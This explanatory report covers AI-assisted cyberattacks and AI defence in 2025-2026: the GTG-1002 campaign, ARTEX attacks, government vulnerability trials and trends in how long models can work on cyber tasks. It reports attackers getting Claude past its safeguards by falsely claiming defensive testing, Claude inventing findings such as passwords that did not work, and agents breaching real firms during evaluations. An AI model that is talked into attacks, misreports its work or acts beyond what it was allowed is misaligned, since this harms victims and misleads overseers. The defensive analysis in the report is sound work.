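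The fullest evidence comes from the companies that run the models, because their logs contain both the attackers' instructions and the model's replies. The best-known account based on these logs is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). But a provider can see only the use of its own service, so its logs miss other attacks, including those by attackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own machines. Its totals can also overcount attacks, since it may ban an account for planning a break-in that never happened. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 tracked groups under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, though those groups didn't necessarily break into anything.

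Investigators can also examine the attackers' tools. Much of the 2026 evidence concerns ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing that appeared in July. A user connects ARTEX to almost any LLM and sets a goal, and the program directs a team of agents to pursue it. Many users leave the control panel open to the internet, which allows researchers to count these panels. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the security firm Censys had found more than 1,600 by early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) gives a total of 8,427 between June and late November, about 90% of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October. These counts include panels run by researchers and authorised testers, and they miss any that users have hidden.

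Attackers may leave the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program sends to identify itself to a website, according to the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). (Constantin's 2026 article *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* explains that US agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) Searching for "artex" catches only careless attackers, because others change the label to something reassuring, such as "authorized". It may also catch people running permitted tests.

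Speed is the least specific sign of AI use. The FBI lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords as characteristic of agents. Ordinary scripts can also send thousands of requests a minute. An investigator who relies on speed alone will count some attacks that involved no AI and miss agents that deliberately work slowly. Adapting to an unexpected failure is better evidence, but a skilled person with good scripts can do that too.

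People also tend to blame new tools for unrelated problems. The FBI issued its first alert about ARTEX in November, during a series of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the US aviation regulator. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking ARTEX to the outages.

### The main cases, starting with the most autonomous

Some of the most autonomous intrusions on record happened by accident during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that those in the summer of 2026 involved models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies. The models mostly used basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. The evidence is unusually good because the developers could study their own records of the tests. The cases show that an agent can get into some real organisations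 without a criminal guiding it.

Among deliberate attacks, the JADEPUFFER ransomware case seems to have needed the least human help. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER*, a law firm's commentary, describes an AI agent that recovered from failures and completed the intrusion without continuous human decisions. The attack began with a publicly known flaw, followed by password discovery, lateral movement and encryption. The firm credits the agent with "many" of these activities but does not say it carried out all of them.

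#### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and banned its accounts. According to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it that it was running defensive tests for a security firm.

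Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation, but this share depends heavily on what one counts. If an agent runs 900 commands and a person makes five decisions, the agent has performed over 99% of the actions, even though those five decisions may include which company to attack and whether to steal its data. Anthropic also estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, which is a more informative measure of the attackers' role than the percentage.

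Claude also invented some of its results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its findings.

Outside researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other defenders search their own records for the same activity. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, said he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but soon after publication corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction made the attack look much less superhuman but didn't help outsiders verify the rest of Anthropic's account.

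The general claim is easier to believe after the events of 2026, because many groups now automate much of an intrusion with cheaper models. But this doesn't confirm the 80–90% figure, which is still based on logs that only Anthropic holds.

#### ConnectWise and other ARTEX campaigns

In October 2026, attackers used stolen credentials from ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service to sign in to its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, after matching internet addresses published by ConnectWise with those in its own investigations. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that, after the sign-in at some customers, AI agents explored the directory of accounts, added credentials so that the attackers could return, and changed privileged roles.

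A few days earlier, the group had used AI agents to try to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. The agents made more than 151,000 failed attempts over four days and did not get into any account. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that nearly 98% of the activity returned a message that the account was locked. If that share applies to all the failures, only about 3,000 attempts could have tested a password.

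Reports of the campaign differ on how far the attack got. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer systems), but did not say how many it had compromised. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the attack "enabled access to" those tenants. A later copy of the alert, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), refers only to "attempted sign-ins". Anyone who relied on the first version of the alert would have counted every attempt as a break-in.

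It is also uncertain how much the agents did unaided. Microsoft says ARTEX needs little human interaction, but this describes what the software can do, not necessarily how it was used in this attack. *AI, Scripts, Operator*, by the security firm Huntress, finds that the firm's own data are consistent with Microsoft's account and calls the attack "scripted tooling, steered by an operator". Both descriptions could be accurate if a person chose the targets and approach, agents handled the steps that required judgement, and scripts did the repetitive work.

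Other ARTEX attacks caused clear harm. The FBI cites a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Amazon found that a group stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the models that searched for more credentials.

#### The European Commission

The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October 2026 and confirmed it four weeks later. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission caused some of that disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. Investigators knew of no ransom demand and found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly, although the Commission did notify some affected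 individuals.

A spokesperson confirmed that the attackers had used AI tools but didn't name them. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026), the identification of ARTEX comes from an EU official who told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity body, had recognised it. The Commission called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but has not explained which steps the AI performed. The case is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted attackers can disrupt a major institution, but it provides almost no evidence of how autonomously the AI acted.

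### The rise in autumn 2026

On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the British agency NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026).

The two statements are compatible, partly because of their timing. By September, ARTEX had been public for only about two months, and the FBI dates its first malicious use to August. The ConnectWise and Commission attacks both happened in October, the month in which Microsoft executive vice president Igor Tsyganskiy said a wave of AI-driven attacks had begun.

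They also refer to different quantities. The September report concerned attacks in general, while the NCSC was describing those that involve AI. If a country has 1,000 serious incidents every month, and the number in which attackers use AI rises from 20 to 100, AI-assisted attacks have increased fivefold but the total hasn't changed.

Better recognition could also explain part of the increase. After Microsoft and the FBI published ways to identify ARTEX, investigators could spot it in incidents they would previously have recorded as ordinary automated attacks. The NCSC gave no figures that could be used to estimate this effect. It seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the tool was new and its use spread quickly.

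American agencies reported a similar pattern. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The FBI's December notice doesn't name any victims (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany describe familiar attacks moving faster (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

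Some of this agreement probably comes from several organisations repeating the same observation. For example, the FBI's statement that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours matches Microsoft's account of Storm-0940, and the FBI cites the same source for it as for the ConnectWise attack. AI-assisted attacks almost certainly increased in the autumn, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much.

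### How the attacks compare with range results

Real attackers have generally kept more control over the AI than AISI did on Zero Energy. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. JADEPUFFER comes closest to the range results, while ConnectWise's evidence suggests a mixture of agents, scripts and human direction.

The difference in novelty is larger. Zero Energy required original research, whereas the NCSC says that in the attacks it has seen, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). CISA likewise found that the new tools change neither attackers' techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target. Standard protection has stopped some of these attacks. The FBI records that security software on the machines blocked attempts to spread to the servers that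 control a network's accounts, although similar protection didn't stop the models on Zero Energy.

Real targets are harder to compare with simulated ones. The victims include banks, government bodies and defence companies, which are far more important than any simulated company. But a breach at one of them is not evidence that the agent defeated strong security, because attackers often entered through systems that the organisation had neglected. According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in supplier portals, old services and other systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications.

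Speed is also a poor guide to ability. Some of Storm-0940's intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range took more than fifteen, but the model had a much harder task. Storm-0940 could also abandon difficult targets, and most of its attempts failed, whereas AISI's models had to keep working on one network.

### Why the attacks are simpler than the tests

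#### Access limits and safeguards

Ordinary criminals can't buy the safeguard-free model versions that AISI tested. ARTEX can connect to Claude and GPT models, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributed this to the models' low cost, adequate capability and lack of observable guardrails. This is fairly good evidence that safeguards affect which models attackers choose, though price might have led many of them to the same choice.

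The limits are far from complete. The NCSC mentions illegal resellers of model access, and the credential thefts that Amazon found gave attackers access at someone else's expense. An attacker with a stolen credential avoids identity checks and payment, but the model may still refuse a harmful request. The 2025 espionage group got round refusals as well, by giving Claude a false account of what the group was doing. Safeguards can therefore explain why attackers seldom use the strongest models at full capability, but they don't keep determined groups from using good ones.

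#### Attackers' incentives

Attackers may also not need a better model. Suppose a cheap model costs $2 per target and gets into one organisation in twenty, or $40 per success. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so it would cost about four times as much per success even if it never failed. For a criminal who doesn't mind which organisation pays, the cheap model is the better choice as long as enough organisations leave known flaws unpatched.

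This explanation also fits the attackers' preference for neglected systems and the noisiness of their attacks. The NCSC says the current tools are easy to detect, but detection matters little to an attacker who expects most attempts to fail and can move on to another target.

An attack that succeeds one time in twenty is less useful for espionage, where the attacker wants one particular organisation and hopes to remain unnoticed for months. Yet Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool to speed up their existing work, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group. Such groups may use easily detected agents for preliminary searches and keep their better methods for the targets they value most. If so, investigators would see the searches far more often than the better methods.

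#### Poor visibility

Investigators recognise AI use mainly in noisy attacks with exposed control panels or telltale labels. A quiet agent that used a new flaw might leave no sign of AI. Investigators also can't tell from a flaw whether a person or a model discovered it, so if an attacker used a model to find a zero-day and then broke in by hand, the victim would see an ordinary, skilled intrusion.

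Detection delays also hide recent attacks. If espionage intrusions still take a median of 122 days to detect, as in Mandiant's data, half of those that began on 1 September 2026 will still be undiscovered on 1 January 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so investigators have had little time to find espionage that used models of its generation.

The attacks that investigators did see relied on known weaknesses. Poor visibility can't explain this. Attackers' incentives explain it better, and safeguards explain some of it. Original, AI-discovered attacks are absent from the public record, but this is weak evidence that nobody is carrying them out, because they are the attacks that investigators are least able to recognise with current methods.

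## AI defence in operation

Defenders could have prevented many of the AI-assisted attacks seen in 2026 by fixing known weaknesses. Organisations now use AI to search for such weaknesses and to help handle alerts. They are more cautious about letting it change a working system, because a mistake there can do as much damage as an attack.

### What AI may do without approval

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a blog post by its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, offers a framework for judging the risk of automating a defensive task. Martin lists its five criteria as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. An action is safer to automate if it affects few machines, does little harm when it is wrong, doesn't touch essential systems, has a predictable result and is easy to undo.

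By these criteria, investigating an incident is one of the easier tasks to hand over to AI. A model that reads the accountancy practice's logs and describes what happened changes nothing on the network, and an analyst can check the description before anyone acts on it. Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk work such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts.

Sorting alerts is similar if the model only decides which ones an analyst should read first. It is riskier if the model can also dismiss alerts that nobody will then read. Suppose an intrusion raises five alerts and the model has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it dismisses all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the alerts all concern one program that the model has misclassified as harmless, it will probably dismiss them together, and the chance of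 missing the intrusion is closer to 10%.

Automatic containment is the hardest task to justify, because isolating the practice's file server would stop everyone's work. Companies already let playbooks isolate machines, but a playbook always responds to the same alert with the same action. An LLM agent may respond differently each time, so its owner has to limit its powers in advance, for example by letting it isolate laptops but not servers. NCSC guidance from August 2026, which DIGIT summarises, recommends deciding first how much autonomy an agent needs. Some agents only make suggestions, while others can act on working systems.

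Defenders are also under pressure to act sooner. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the US agency issued new defensive guidance as AI-driven attacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure spread.

### The British government's trial on its own code

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, published by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre in June 2026, describes a trial in which nine government organisations spent a month using frontier models to search their public code. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry, held weekly in-person sessions with specialists from the NCSC and AISI, gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools.

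Public code was a convenient place to start. It had passed checks before publication, so departments could send it to model providers with little further review. Attackers can also read it, which made the search more urgent.

The teams approached the task in different ways:

- One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, each of which challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place.
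- Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first and treated their results as leads. Models then read the code, looked for ways to combine separate weaknesses into an attack, and checked whether each finding was plausible.
- A third team turned an audit of hundreds of services into five sets of reusable instructions, so that different people could run the same checks on every repository.

In all of these approaches, people stayed involved in the important decisions. The first team's agents ran the search by themselves, but a person read every line of the results and rechecked whether the weakness was exposed before passing it on.

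The trial produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each. Each new weakness cost more than that, because the figure excludes staff time and departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had protected them in other ways. The most serious weaknesses could have let attackers bypass a login, reach data or run their own code. One, in the automation behind an important digital service, might have let an outsider steal access credentials and alter the project's code. Departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

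#### Why a benchmark was not enough

The centre ran the trial because it considered tests in synthetic environments a limited guide to real use. A model can score well on a benchmark without helping anyone repair a real flaw, because the task usually ends when the model finds the flaw. A department also has to work out whether outsiders can reach the affected code, whether another control already blocks the attack, and how to fit the repair into its existing work. The centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing" after agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could check them.

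But the trial can't replace a benchmark either. Nobody knows how many flaws the code contained, so the share the models missed is unknown. The centre also didn't compare the models with traditional scanners working alone, although it notes that the models could trace a weakness from one service to another, which those scanners can't do.

The centre also concluded that how teams used a model mattered more than which one they chose, because many recent models scan code similarly well if the task is well designed. This seems to conflict with Mozilla's experience of finding far more flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview than with an older model. The results may differ because experts and automated tools have searched Firefox for years, so its remaining flaws are probably harder to find than those in an ordinary government service.

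Okta's *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the identity-management company, which had pre-release access to models, got its best results when experts and agents worked together and taught each other.

### Searching a cloud platform for mistakes

Attackers can exploit mistakes in how a system is set up, as well as flaws in its code. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes a two-week search for such mistakes in the institute's own research platform. The engineers used a separate staging copy that held no real data. They assumed an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal credentials.

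They tried three methods, which gave the models different amounts of freedom:

| Method | What the model could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source code | Report problems | The most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
| Automated probing | Act on its own in the staging version | A route to other users' data |
| Working with a security researcher | Act only after the researcher approved each step | A route to other users' data |

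The attack route combined five steps and required no action from the victim. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. Because the staging version was set up like the live platform, the engineers could apply the same fixes to both.

Reading the source code was the easiest method to start, but it took the most human time because the models reported deliberate design choices as faults and overlooked protections elsewhere in the code. AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate the serious findings from the rest. The other two methods took longer to set up but gave more conclusive results, since reaching another user's data proves that a flaw is real. The third method needed approval at each step, which required a researcher's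 attention throughout, but it still found the flaw.

The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring, which was the same as on the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. An organisation with only the basic system would have had no alerts for an AI to sort or investigate.

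### More repairs than organisations can install

Finding a flaw protects users only after they install the fix, and the number of fixes has risen sharply. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in its October 2026 release. That is more than it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) puts the September release at nearly 1,000, already about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft attributes the increase in discoveries to language models.

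Other software has followed the same pattern. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech in early November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

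A simple formula shows why this strains the organisations that install the repairs. If λ repairs arrive each day and each waits W days, the average number waiting is

L = λW

At the old rate of about 100 repairs a month, a company that needed all of Microsoft's repairs and took 43 days to install each one (the median in Verizon's data) would have about 140 publicly known flaws unrepaired at any time. At October's rate, it would have about 2,000. To get back to 140, it would have to install each repair in about three days. Few companies use all of Microsoft's products, so the real numbers would be smaller, but the proportions would be similar.

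Finding flaws faster makes software safer for everyone who updates promptly, but it can leave a slow organisation worse off for a time, because attackers can use a published patch to work out the flaw it fixes. According to the NCSC's annual report, even state-linked attackers often get in through flaws for which a patch was available but not installed.

Installing all the repairs at once is also risky. Suppliers combine many repairs in one update, so a company doesn't have to install 1,413 separately, but a larger update changes more code. If each repair had a 1 in 5,000 chance of breaking something the company relies on, an update with 100 repairs would break something about 2% of the time, and one with 1,413 about 25% of the time. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body, warning that faster patching could cause operational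 problems if firms' testing and recovery can't adapt.

In the summary of *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), the NCSC had urged organisations to prepare for patches that would address "decades of technical debt", a backlog of postponed maintenance.

### Chismon's case that attackers can use agents more freely

Chismon's September post begins with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical while defenders' are all political. Attackers usually know whether an action has worked, because an exploit either gives them access or doesn't. Automated systems do well with such clear signals. A defender who blocks a connection and sees no attack afterwards may have stopped an intruder or blocked a customer.

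An attacker also usually loses little from a failed attempt, while a defender's mistake can disrupt systems the organisation needs. A patch might disable the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to work remotely. Chismon writes that to some board members, a defensive mistake that shut down the company's IT would look much like an attack, except that they can't complain to an attacker. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

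A short calculation makes the asymmetry clearer. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, B the loss that an action prevents if it is, and C the disruption it causes if it isn't. The action is worthwhile on average if pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose disconnecting the practice's file server would prevent a loss of £40,000 in a real attack and cost £10,000 in a false alarm. The defender should act only if the alert is at least 20% likely to be genuine. A failed attempt costs an attacker almost nothing, so almost any chance of success justifies trying. Storm-0940's agents could make tens of thousands of wrong password guesses and keep going, but a defensive agent that took 200 actions a day and was right 99% of the time would cause two disruptions a day.

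The formula can also help decide which actions to automate first. If the agent can isolate one laptop for a few minutes while a person checks, a false alarm might cost only £200. With B unchanged, the threshold falls from 20% to about 0.5%. Reversible actions that affect few machines can therefore be worthwhile even when the agent is usually wrong, though staff may lose patience at a false-alarm rate well below what the formula allows.

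Requiring human approval also has a drawback, because B shrinks while the intruder keeps working. Little is lost if someone can approve an action within ten minutes, but an alert that waits until the office opens may be useless against intruders as fast as Storm-0940. Chismon's argument is strong against letting agents do whatever they judge best, but weaker against letting them take a few small, reversible steps that people have approved in advance.

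### The defender's advantages

The NCSC's annual report, published six weeks after Chismon's post, is more optimistic. The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the environment, can monitor and change it, and can define acceptable behaviour, but says they will realise this advantage only with investment and disciplined use of AI.

Knowledge of the network helps defenders if they give it to the model. AISI's engineers could give models the platform's source code and a legitimate account, which an outside attacker would have had to steal. But the models couldn't tell from the code which apparent faults were deliberate, so the engineers had to explain this. Many organisations know much less about their systems than AISI knows about its own, and an attacker who scans the internet may find a server that its owner has forgotten.

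Early access to models gives some defenders extra time. Computer Weekly describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a head start for some of the world's largest technology companies. A small accountancy practice can't take part, but it benefits when those companies repair the products it uses.

A head start is more useful when repairs reach users quickly. AISI's work suggests that freely downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A five-month head start would give partners about 150 days. If a developer takes two weeks to write a patch, as with the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, and a customer takes 43 days to install it, partners have to find the flaw in the first 93 days. They have even less time if attackers steal access to the best models.

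The third and largest advantage is that Microsoft repairs a flaw for every customer, whereas attackers have to break into each victim separately. Krebs reports that attackers were known to have exploited only one of the October flaws before Microsoft released the repairs. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, saw the release as evidence that well-run suppliers and their customers were benefiting. But the advantage is limited to shared software. AISI's five-step route depended on how one institution had configured its platform, and no supplier could have repaired every similar mistake elsewhere.

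These advantages matter most before an attack, whereas Chismon's objection is strongest once one is under way. The two conflict when an organisation installs a patch, because it has to change a working system to benefit from somebody else's repair. Even the safest-looking defensive action can go wrong, as in his example of a patch that disables the VPN.

### Programmes to widen access

The British government is trying to extend these tools beyond large technology companies. The coordination centre plans a second phase of its trial with more departments, more models and private code. Martin also describes Project DROMOS, a government programme that may be the same trial under another name. The project began as a four-week pilot and expanded into live government environments, where it found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. The new £70 million National Exposure and Real-Time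 Vulnerability Centre will look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

Cyber Shield is a planned national network of defensive agents. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build agents that work inside organisations. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase, which will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages red agents finding weaknesses and blue agents defending against them, possibly without human intervention.

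That goes well beyond what Chismon considers safe today. He wrote that agentic defence wasn't ready to rely on, and the NCSC plans a research agenda on the unsolved problems. Both positions are reasonable if the first agents have narrow powers and gain more only after their owners have measured how often they are wrong. That measurement matters because some of the trained defenders on the Swedish range caused more disruption than the attack they were meant to stop.

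### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin). On 1 December 2026, the day AISI published the result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risks and suggested that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

According to KBY Technologies' summary, the NCSC said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet the NCSC's basic security standards. It also thought such attacks would probably be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds in time.

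Its advice has three priorities:

- **Reduce what is exposed to the internet.** Organisations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be reachable, and monitor the rest continuously. They should install patches there "within hours (rather than days)".
- **Remove old systems.** If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that intruders may already be inside.
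- **Strengthen everything else.** This includes replacing passwords with passkeys, which resist phishing, testing backups and practising the response to an incident.

The NCSC acknowledges that these priorities are not new, and none of them requires a defensive agent. Zero Energy hardly tested the stage of an attack that the first priority addresses, because the models started with a connection inside the network. The attacks seen in the autumn are better evidence for that priority, since many of them began with neglected systems on the internet.

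The order of priorities makes the demand for speed more realistic. No company can test and install a thousand patches on every machine within hours, but the accountancy practice might manage to patch the one device through which its staff connect from home that quickly. The NCSC also suggests moving many exposed systems behind a VPN. This reduces the number of ways in but makes the VPN more important, and Whitehouse noted in October that attackers were exploiting VPNs again. The practice would then depend heavily on patching that device quickly, and on having a way to work if the patch breaks it.

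## Trend lines and official forecasts, checked against events

How quickly an organisation must improve its defences depends on how fast attackers' tools improve. AISI has tried to measure that speed with artificial tasks, and intelligence agencies have published forecasts based on secret and public evidence. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check against events.

### How a time horizon is calculated

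A time horizon summarises a model's results on many tasks as a single length of time. For AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, researchers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on the tasks and worked out how its success rate fell as the tasks got longer. In the method AISI borrowed from METR, the curve has this form:

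P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and h is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The number k sets how sharply success falls on longer tasks. If k = 1 and h is one hour, the model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore one hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%.

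AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like AISI's own, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

If every estimate of how long a task takes humans were double the true time, every horizon would also be double its true value, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors only in the estimates for long tasks would distort the doubling time, because they would mostly affect the newest models. AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks, so such errors are a real concern.

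Horizons vary widely between studies and are harder to compare than growth rates. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models in mid-2025 had a 50% chance of completing six-minute tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a figure of over an hour for the same period. The two used different tasks, and *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists single-shot testing as a limitation of the earlier work.

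### How fast the horizons have grown

AISI's first published estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling time of eight months. The *Trends Report* describes this as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. In February 2026, AISI estimated 4.7 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks.

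If a horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year:

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Five cyber benchmarks, about 2020 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI's cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI's cyber tasks, from late 2024, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus' cyber tasks, from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
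| Lyptus' cyber tasks, from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, from late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The difference between AISI's two estimates grows quickly. A 16-minute horizon would reach 45 minutes after one year at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would reach about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

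The February figure covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared, so the difference between the estimates doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up that much in the three months between them. The starting date can change the result considerably. The Lyptus study gives 9.8 months when the count starts in 2019 and 5.7 months when it starts in 2024.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the upper limit of its time horizon is very uncertain.

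AISI doesn't appear to have published a newer doubling time for these tasks. It later found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a larger token budget, which suggests that the 4.7-month estimate was already too long.

#### A check against The Last Ones

AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, but a reader could have used it to predict when a model would first succeed in 30% of its attempts at The Last Ones, which takes an expert about 20 hours. With k = 1, Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success corresponds to about two and a half hours at 30%. Reaching 20 hours would take three more doublings. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the prediction would have been autumn 2027 at the slower doubling rate and November 2026 at the faster one.

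Mythos Preview did it in April 2026. Part of the error comes from comparing tasks capped at 2.5 million tokens with a cyber range that allowed 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 was also somewhat behind the best models on cyber tasks. Even so, someone who trusted the faster trend would have expected the result about seven months too late.

### How far behind the downloadable models are

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, block harmful requests and ban accounts. These controls largely disappear once the developer releases the model's weights, because anyone can then run a private copy and remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without restrictions.

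In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on single tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the range The Last Ones, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range comparison weaker because it has few ranges to test on. It also made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap could be slightly smaller.

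The delay can shrink without open-weight models coming closer in ability, if horizons are also doubling faster. If the delay is L months and horizons double every D months, an open-weight model's horizon is 2^(−L/D) times the best closed model's. This gives 50% for an eight-month delay with an eight-month doubling time, and 44% for a delay of 5.5 months with a doubling time of 4.7 months. Defenders have less time before a given capability becomes freely available, but those with the best closed models may have just as large an advantage over attackers who rely on open-weight ones.

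If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026 and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

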